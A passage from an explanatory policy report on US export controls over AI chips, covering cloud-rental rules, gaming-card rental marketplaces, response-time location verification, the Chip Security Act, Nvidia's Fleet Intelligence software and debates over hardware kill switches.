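Detection is less likely if the customer is a front company. A newly registered firm in Singapore could rent the chips and pass the computing power to a Chinese parent that does not appear in its ownership records. This would breach the rule, which covers indirect access, but someone would have to discover the connection. BIS has had very few officers in the region, and a Malaysian company does not have to show its customer files to an American official unless it has agreed to.

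Much also depends on how hard BIS, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the rule, tries to enforce it. According to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. TechSpot reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

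Even so, the rule will probably make large rentals harder to arrange. Reuters expected it to hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysia and Thailand (*US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, The Straits Times, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement (*China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, EconoTimes, 2026). The warning may mean that Beijing expects the rule to have some effect, though it often protests against American controls on principle.

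The rule appears not to cover data centers inside the United States, because installing a chip there involves no export. The 2024 proposal on customer identity would have covered American providers, but a Chinese company can apparently still rent restricted chips in Virginia if no other rule bars it.

### A marketplace for gaming cards

On marketplaces such as Vast.ai, owners rent out their machines by the hour for strangers to run programs on. The owner may be a small company with a few server racks or a gamer whose computer is idle at night.

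The November rule almost certainly does not apply to a typical host. Someone with 100 RTX 5090s can supply 670,000 TPP, less than 6% of the limit. If the cards are in the United States, they have not been exported, and if they are in Poland, the shop that sold them had no reason to expect Chinese renters. A student in Wuhan who rents one card for an evening breaks no rules, though a host who knowingly helped Chinese military intelligence could break rules other than the November one.

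The machines on a marketplace might together exceed 12 million TPP, but it is unclear whether their hosts count as linked data centers. Hosts on a site that only lists machines and takes payment do not seem to, since the machines do not work as a unified whole. Hosts come closer to qualifying when a service automatically spreads one customer's work over hundreds of them. Even then, BIS would have to treat a computer in someone's bedroom as a data center, which seems a strained interpretation.

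There appear to be no reliable public figures for how many gaming cards people rent out or how many renters are in China, but prices are easier to estimate. Hosts generally charged well under a dollar an hour for an RTX 4090 in 2025, but cards have become much more expensive since then. An owner who pays $7,000 for an RTX 5090 and rents it out 60% of the time for two years needs to charge about 67 cents an hour to recover the purchase price, plus roughly 8 cents for electricity.

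Chinese sellers were asking $7,500 for the card in December 2026, which would pay for 10,000 hours of rental at 75 cents an hour. That is almost 14 months of continuous use, or more than three years at eight hours a day. Renting is therefore much cheaper for a researcher who runs occasional experiments, and it doesn't involve a smuggler. A company that runs a service day and night has more reason to buy.

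Renting 1,790 RTX 5090s continuously at that price would cost about $12 million a year. A Chinese company could afford that, but it would have to find that many available cards, manage machines that hosts can switch off at any time, and send its data to strangers' computers. These drawbacks probably limit the use of marketplaces more than export law does.

If BIS restricted these rentals, a host would be unlikely to detect a breach. The host sees only a running program and perhaps a username. The marketplace has the account, the payment details and the network address the customer connects from, but any of these can belong to an intermediary in another country.

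### A provider already inside China

A Chinese cloud company that rents out cards in Shenzhen serves mainly Chinese customers, so the main question is how it got the cards.

Smuggled RTX 5090s were exported illegally in the first place, and renting them out adds little to the offense. RTX 4090s that arrived before November 17, 2023 were imported legally, but the November 2026 rule, read literally, could still require a license for more than about 2,270 of them in one data center, because it covers data centers anywhere and changes of use after delivery. The penalty for continuing without a license is losing access to future exports, which matters little to a company that already cannot freely buy restricted cards.

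Chips imported under a license are subject to the stricter terms of the January 2026 policy, including customer screening and a list of intended remote users. The exporter must also confirm that no banned user will get access, even after the sale, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The law firm Fenwick adds that the list must include users outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

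These terms give BIS a list to compare with later evidence, but BIS would struggle to get that evidence because the customer records are in China, where the law reportedly limits American investigations. A provider that let a defense laboratory use its H200s would probably be caught only if the laboratory mentioned them in a tender or a scientific paper. The threat of losing future shipments gives an honest provider a reason to comply, but very few licensed chips have arrived. The conditions also make licenses impractical for most gaming cards.

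### Is a rental easier to police than a card?

Rental over the internet can in principle be controlled, because a cloud provider can close an account in seconds, whereas a smuggled RTX 5090 is out of reach once it arrives in Shenzhen. Providers also keep records of who paid and how much computing each customer used. If investigators learn in March that a customer belongs to the Chinese military, they can ask the provider to stop the service and hand over the records from January.

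Closing a customer's account disrupts inference more than training. A company that has finished training a model can download it and keep it after losing the account, but a chatbot running on rented chips goes offline immediately. However, the company can restart an open-weight model on another host's card within minutes, so closing one account would achieve little if a competing marketplace accepted the same customer.

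Intermediaries weaken the case further. A firm in Dubai could rent cards from many small hosts, run an open-weight model on them and sell the answers to Chinese companies. The hosts would know only the Dubai firm, because the Chinese companies would have no accounts with them. The November rule refers to "direct or indirect" access to computing power, which might cover this arrangement on a large scale. On a small scale, the wording would not matter because the total computing power would be below the limit.

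BIS could lower the limit, but a limit low enough to cover ordinary hosts would make thousands of gamers responsible for finding out who owns their customers. Giving that duty to the marketplaces would make more sense. There are far fewer of them, they already handle the payments, and they can add up what one customer rents from many hosts. The 2024 proposal would probably have covered the American ones. Some renters would move to marketplaces in other countries, where BIS has less influence because those sites use cards that other people already own and don't need new chips from Nvidia.

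## Would tracking or limits built into the cards work?

Shops, inspectors and cloud providers all struggle to find out where a chip has gone, so some members of Congress want a way to check its location electronically. This is practical for data center chips, which usually stay in one building with a permanent network connection. It would work much less well for gaming cards, and the main bill on the subject appears to leave them out. Another idea, which Nvidia has already tried with gaming cards, is to limit what a card can compute, wherever it is.

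### Measuring distance by response time

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends the result back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so each millisecond allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance:

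maximum distance (km) = 100 × response time (ms)

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 6 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore and the mainland is farther, so the chip can't be in either place.

A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because indirect cable routes, network equipment and the time the chip takes to compute its signature can all make a nearby chip seem far away. Each chip also needs its own secret key, stored where the owner can't copy it. Otherwise, any computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

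How quickly the chip must answer depends on how close it is to China. The table assumes a landmark server in the same city as the chip.

| Chip's location | Approximate distance to China (km) | Response time that rules out China |
|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Ohio | 9,300 | Under 93 ms |
| Singapore | 1,970 | Under 19 ms |
| Tokyo | 1,100 | Under 11 ms |
| Seoul | 350 | Under 3.5 ms |
| Hanoi | 135 | Under 1.3 ms |

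A home internet connection often adds 10 or 20 milliseconds of delay, so the test would work for a gamer in Ohio but usually fail for one in Seoul, even with a server nearby. In Hanoi it could also fail for a data center if the chip took 2 milliseconds to compute its signature.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes locating a chip by combining delay measurements from several servers, or by comparing them with past delays to find the most likely location. The second method can be more precise, but it gives a probable location rather than a physical limit on where the chip could be.

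The cost is modest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. It also notes that the method works only once someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network, so it can't locate boxed cards in a warehouse.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

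Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The US House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

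In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the measure to the annual defense bill. His text gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. The department could choose from several kinds:

- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from an American or other trusted company that it still has the chips
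- location checks by response time
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips

The department could therefore carry out the law without timing any chip's response. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since prosecutors allege that inspectors counted dummy servers.

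Huizenga's definition covers everything in export control entry 3A090, which includes the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, but excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", so gaming cards are exempt. However, the text leaves the department's other export control powers intact, so BIS could in principle still try to impose tracking on gaming cards under existing law.

The Chip Security Act has moved quickly since the summer. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported an effort to add three China-focused export measures to the defense bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on December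 8. That text includes the Chip Security Act, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays Bloomberg.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law. If the negotiators kept Huizenga's definition and deadline, tracking requirements would take effect around the end of 2027 and would not apply to gaming cards.

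The same bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The RTX 5090 is a Blackwell card, but lawmakers probably did not have gaming cards in mind, because Faisal describes the targets as AI processors a generation ahead of the H200.

### What Nvidia has built

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data centers, now called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each server. The program sends data to Nvidia's cloud service on the chips' condition and, as TechSpot reported, their physical location. Nvidia says the service can also confirm a chip's identity cryptographically, a process called attestation.

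In November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the software covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that BIS uses the records in its audits. Those GPUs are still a small share of the total. BIS approved almost nine times as many AI chips for China alone between December 2025 and May 2026, although few of them shipped.

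The software also has gaps. According to Converge Digest, it can monitor Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation doesn't work on Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. Customers manage the software themselves, so a dishonest one could leave it off some servers. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the reports with its sales records.

Nvidia has apparently been more confident about tracking in private than its trade association has been in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put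 it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. His account is plausible because Fleet Intelligence already does some of this tracking.

Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence only for data center products. The supported list does not include the RTX 4090's generation, Ada Lovelace, even in its server form, the L40S. The RTX 5090 is more promising because it has the same silicon as the RTX Pro 6000, a professional card whose server version supports attestation. The RTX 5090 may therefore contain the necessary circuits, but Nvidia has not said whether each card has a usable key.

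### Why gaming cards are harder to track

Even if the next gaming card had a suitable key, it would not help track the cards people already own, probably millions of them. Nvidia could perhaps add a location check to some of them through a software update, but a workshop in Shenzhen would have no reason to install it.

A smuggled card also doesn't need the internet, because an open-weight model can run offline. If a card didn't respond, BIS could not tell whether it had been smuggled or was sitting in a gamer's closet. If 500,000 cards had to respond once a month and 1% failed to, BIS would have 5,000 missing cards to investigate every month. BIS can call the operator of a data center that misses a check, but for a gaming card it would at best have the name of the first buyer.

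Finding a card in China wouldn't always prove an offense either, since some arrived legally. Owners outside China can legally sell their cards to neighbors or take them to Germany on vacation. BIS would need to track these changes, which would mean recording where private citizens keep their computers. Buyers might object to that, since some Micro Center customers disliked even a paper pledge.

A repair shop could remove a separate tracking part on the circuit board by moving the GPU chip to a new board, but a key built into the chip would move with it.

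Supporters of tracking can reply that it doesn't have to cover everyone, and that BIS could start with new models to avoid having to update old cards. But the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 would remain useful for years, and their resale value would rise if buyers wanted cards without tracking.

Alternatively, BIS could require tracking only for large buyers, which would leave ordinary gamers alone. Several hundred RTX 5090s in one building are much like a data center, and a seller could make location checks a condition of the sale. However, Nvidia's driver license already forbids using gaming cards in data centers, so some of these buyers have a reason to hide it. A smuggler could also buy in smaller lots to avoid the checks.

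Tracking might be more useful for finding where smuggled cards were diverted than for supervising owners. If 300 cards from one shipment connected to Nvidia's update servers from China, the company would know which distributor to question. This would work even if only some cards responded and Nvidia could identify only the country they were in. Most AI servers might never appear in the data, but some smuggled cards presumably go to gamers who install updates.

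A stricter system could make new cards run slowly until they had confirmed their location online. This would give smugglers a reason to connect the cards, but a single check at first use would not stop someone from moving a card later. Repeated checks would inconvenience lawful owners with poor connections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* discusses chips that restrict themselves in places under export controls, but Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to require such "geofencing" or a kill switch.

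### The cryptocurrency mining limiter

Nvidia's first major attempt to restrict how people use its gaming cards was aimed at cryptocurrency mining and was unrelated to China. Graphics cards were in severe shortage in early 2021, partly because miners were buying them in bulk. That February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, at about half speed. The company said it wanted gamers to get the cards, and it launched separate processors for miners at the same time.

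Nvidia accidentally lifted the mining limit on some cards within weeks. In May 2021 it introduced a stronger version and extended it to several other models, which it sold under the label "Lite Hash Rate". By August miners were getting roughly 70% of full speed from the limited cards, and by May 2022 they were getting all of it.

Ethereum stopped relying on mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose. Nvidia left it out of the RTX 4090, which came out the following month.

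The limiter probably made gaming cards somewhat less attractive to miners while it worked. But Nvidia was limiting one well-known calculation that games didn't need. AI would be much harder to limit because it involves many programs, and because games now use the same kind of arithmetic.

### Can a card limit AI without spoiling games?

Nvidia probably restricts the RTX 5090 D's AI performance through firmware. The restriction seems to be a general speed limit rather than a feature that detects and blocks AI programs, because Nvidia would be unlikely to advertise 2,375 trillion AI operations per second for a card that blocked them.

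The speed limit slows some AI work. If arithmetic is the only bottleneck, the limited card takes about 40% longer than an RTX 5090 to read a long prompt. But when the card serves one user, memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it writes an answer, and the two cards have the same bandwidth.

A stricter limit on arithmetic wouldn't change this unless it was extreme. The RTX 5090 D's memory bandwidth allows up to 119 tokens per second with a 4-bit model of 30 billion parameters. At 60 billion operations per token, that takes about 7 trillion operations per second. The card can do almost 1,200 trillion at 4 bits, so generating text uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Some programs convert the numbers to 16 bits first, which lowers the card's peak rate, but they would still use only a few percent of that capacity.

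To slow this user down, Nvidia would have to remove well over 90% of the card's AI speed. Games would run much worse, because many rely on DLSS, Nvidia's technology for generating parts of the picture with a neural network. Since January 2025, DLSS has used a transformer, the same broad type of model that chatbots use. A few games also run small language models so that players can talk to characters. A limiter that detected AI arithmetic would detect it in both DLSS and these language models.

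Nvidia could instead try to block particular AI programs, or allow only programs it had approved. Developers change their software constantly, so a list of forbidden programs would soon be out of date. An approved list would be harder to get around but would shut out students, researchers and artists who write or download their own tools. Cutting memory bandwidth, as Nvidia did with the RTX 5090 D v2, is a better way to slow inference because the card doesn't have to identify the program.

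### Back doors and remote shutdown

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location verification would create new vulnerabilities in American chips and the systems that depend on them. The risk depends on what the feature can do. A chip that only signs a number gives an attacker little to exploit, though a spy or burglar could still use a stolen database of locations. A remote shutdown command would be much more dangerous, because anyone who stole the means to send it could disable computers worldwide.

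Huizenga's text partly addresses this concern, since it does not direct the Commerce Department to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Nvidia has also published the code of the program that customers install for Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest reports that the program can read data from a server but not change its settings.

Just proposing to build tracking into chips caused trouble for Nvidia in China. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a data center chip. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American AI experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

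Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, added a few days later that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any deliberate weakness. He said features like finding a lost phone were different because they were optional and the user controlled them. That distinction became less clear in November 2026, when Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies.

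Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, so its questions are weak evidence of a security flaw. But distrust of the chips could reduce Nvidia's lawful sales in other countries too. Some Chinese buyers, particularly military ones, might also avoid smuggled RTX 5090s if they thought the cards could reveal their location. The most cautious buyers would keep the cards offline, which would prevent tracking but still let them run open-weight models.
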